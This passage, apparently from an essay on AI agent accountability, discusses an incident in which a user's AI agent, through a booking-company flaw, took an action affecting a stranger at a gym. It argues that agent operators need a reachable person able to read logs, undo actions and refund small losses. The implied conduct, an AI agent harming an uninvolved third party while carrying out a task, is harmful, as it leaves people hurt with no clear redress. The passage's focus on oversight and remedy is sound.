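Finally, outsiders need a person to contact. The booking company told Australia's ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, Anthropic didn't respond to the ABC, and apparently nobody told the stranger, though Andrew had his agent write to the booking company about the flaw. The stranger had no account with an AI company and no reason to suspect that one was involved, so the gym's front desk was the obvious place to ask. Staff there would have needed a way to pass the complaint to whoever ran the agent. That operator should have someone who can read the log, undo the action and approve a payment of up to, say, $100 without consulting a lawyer. A million identical errors would overwhelm that person, which is another reason to refund those automatically and keep the staff for cases that don't fit the pattern.
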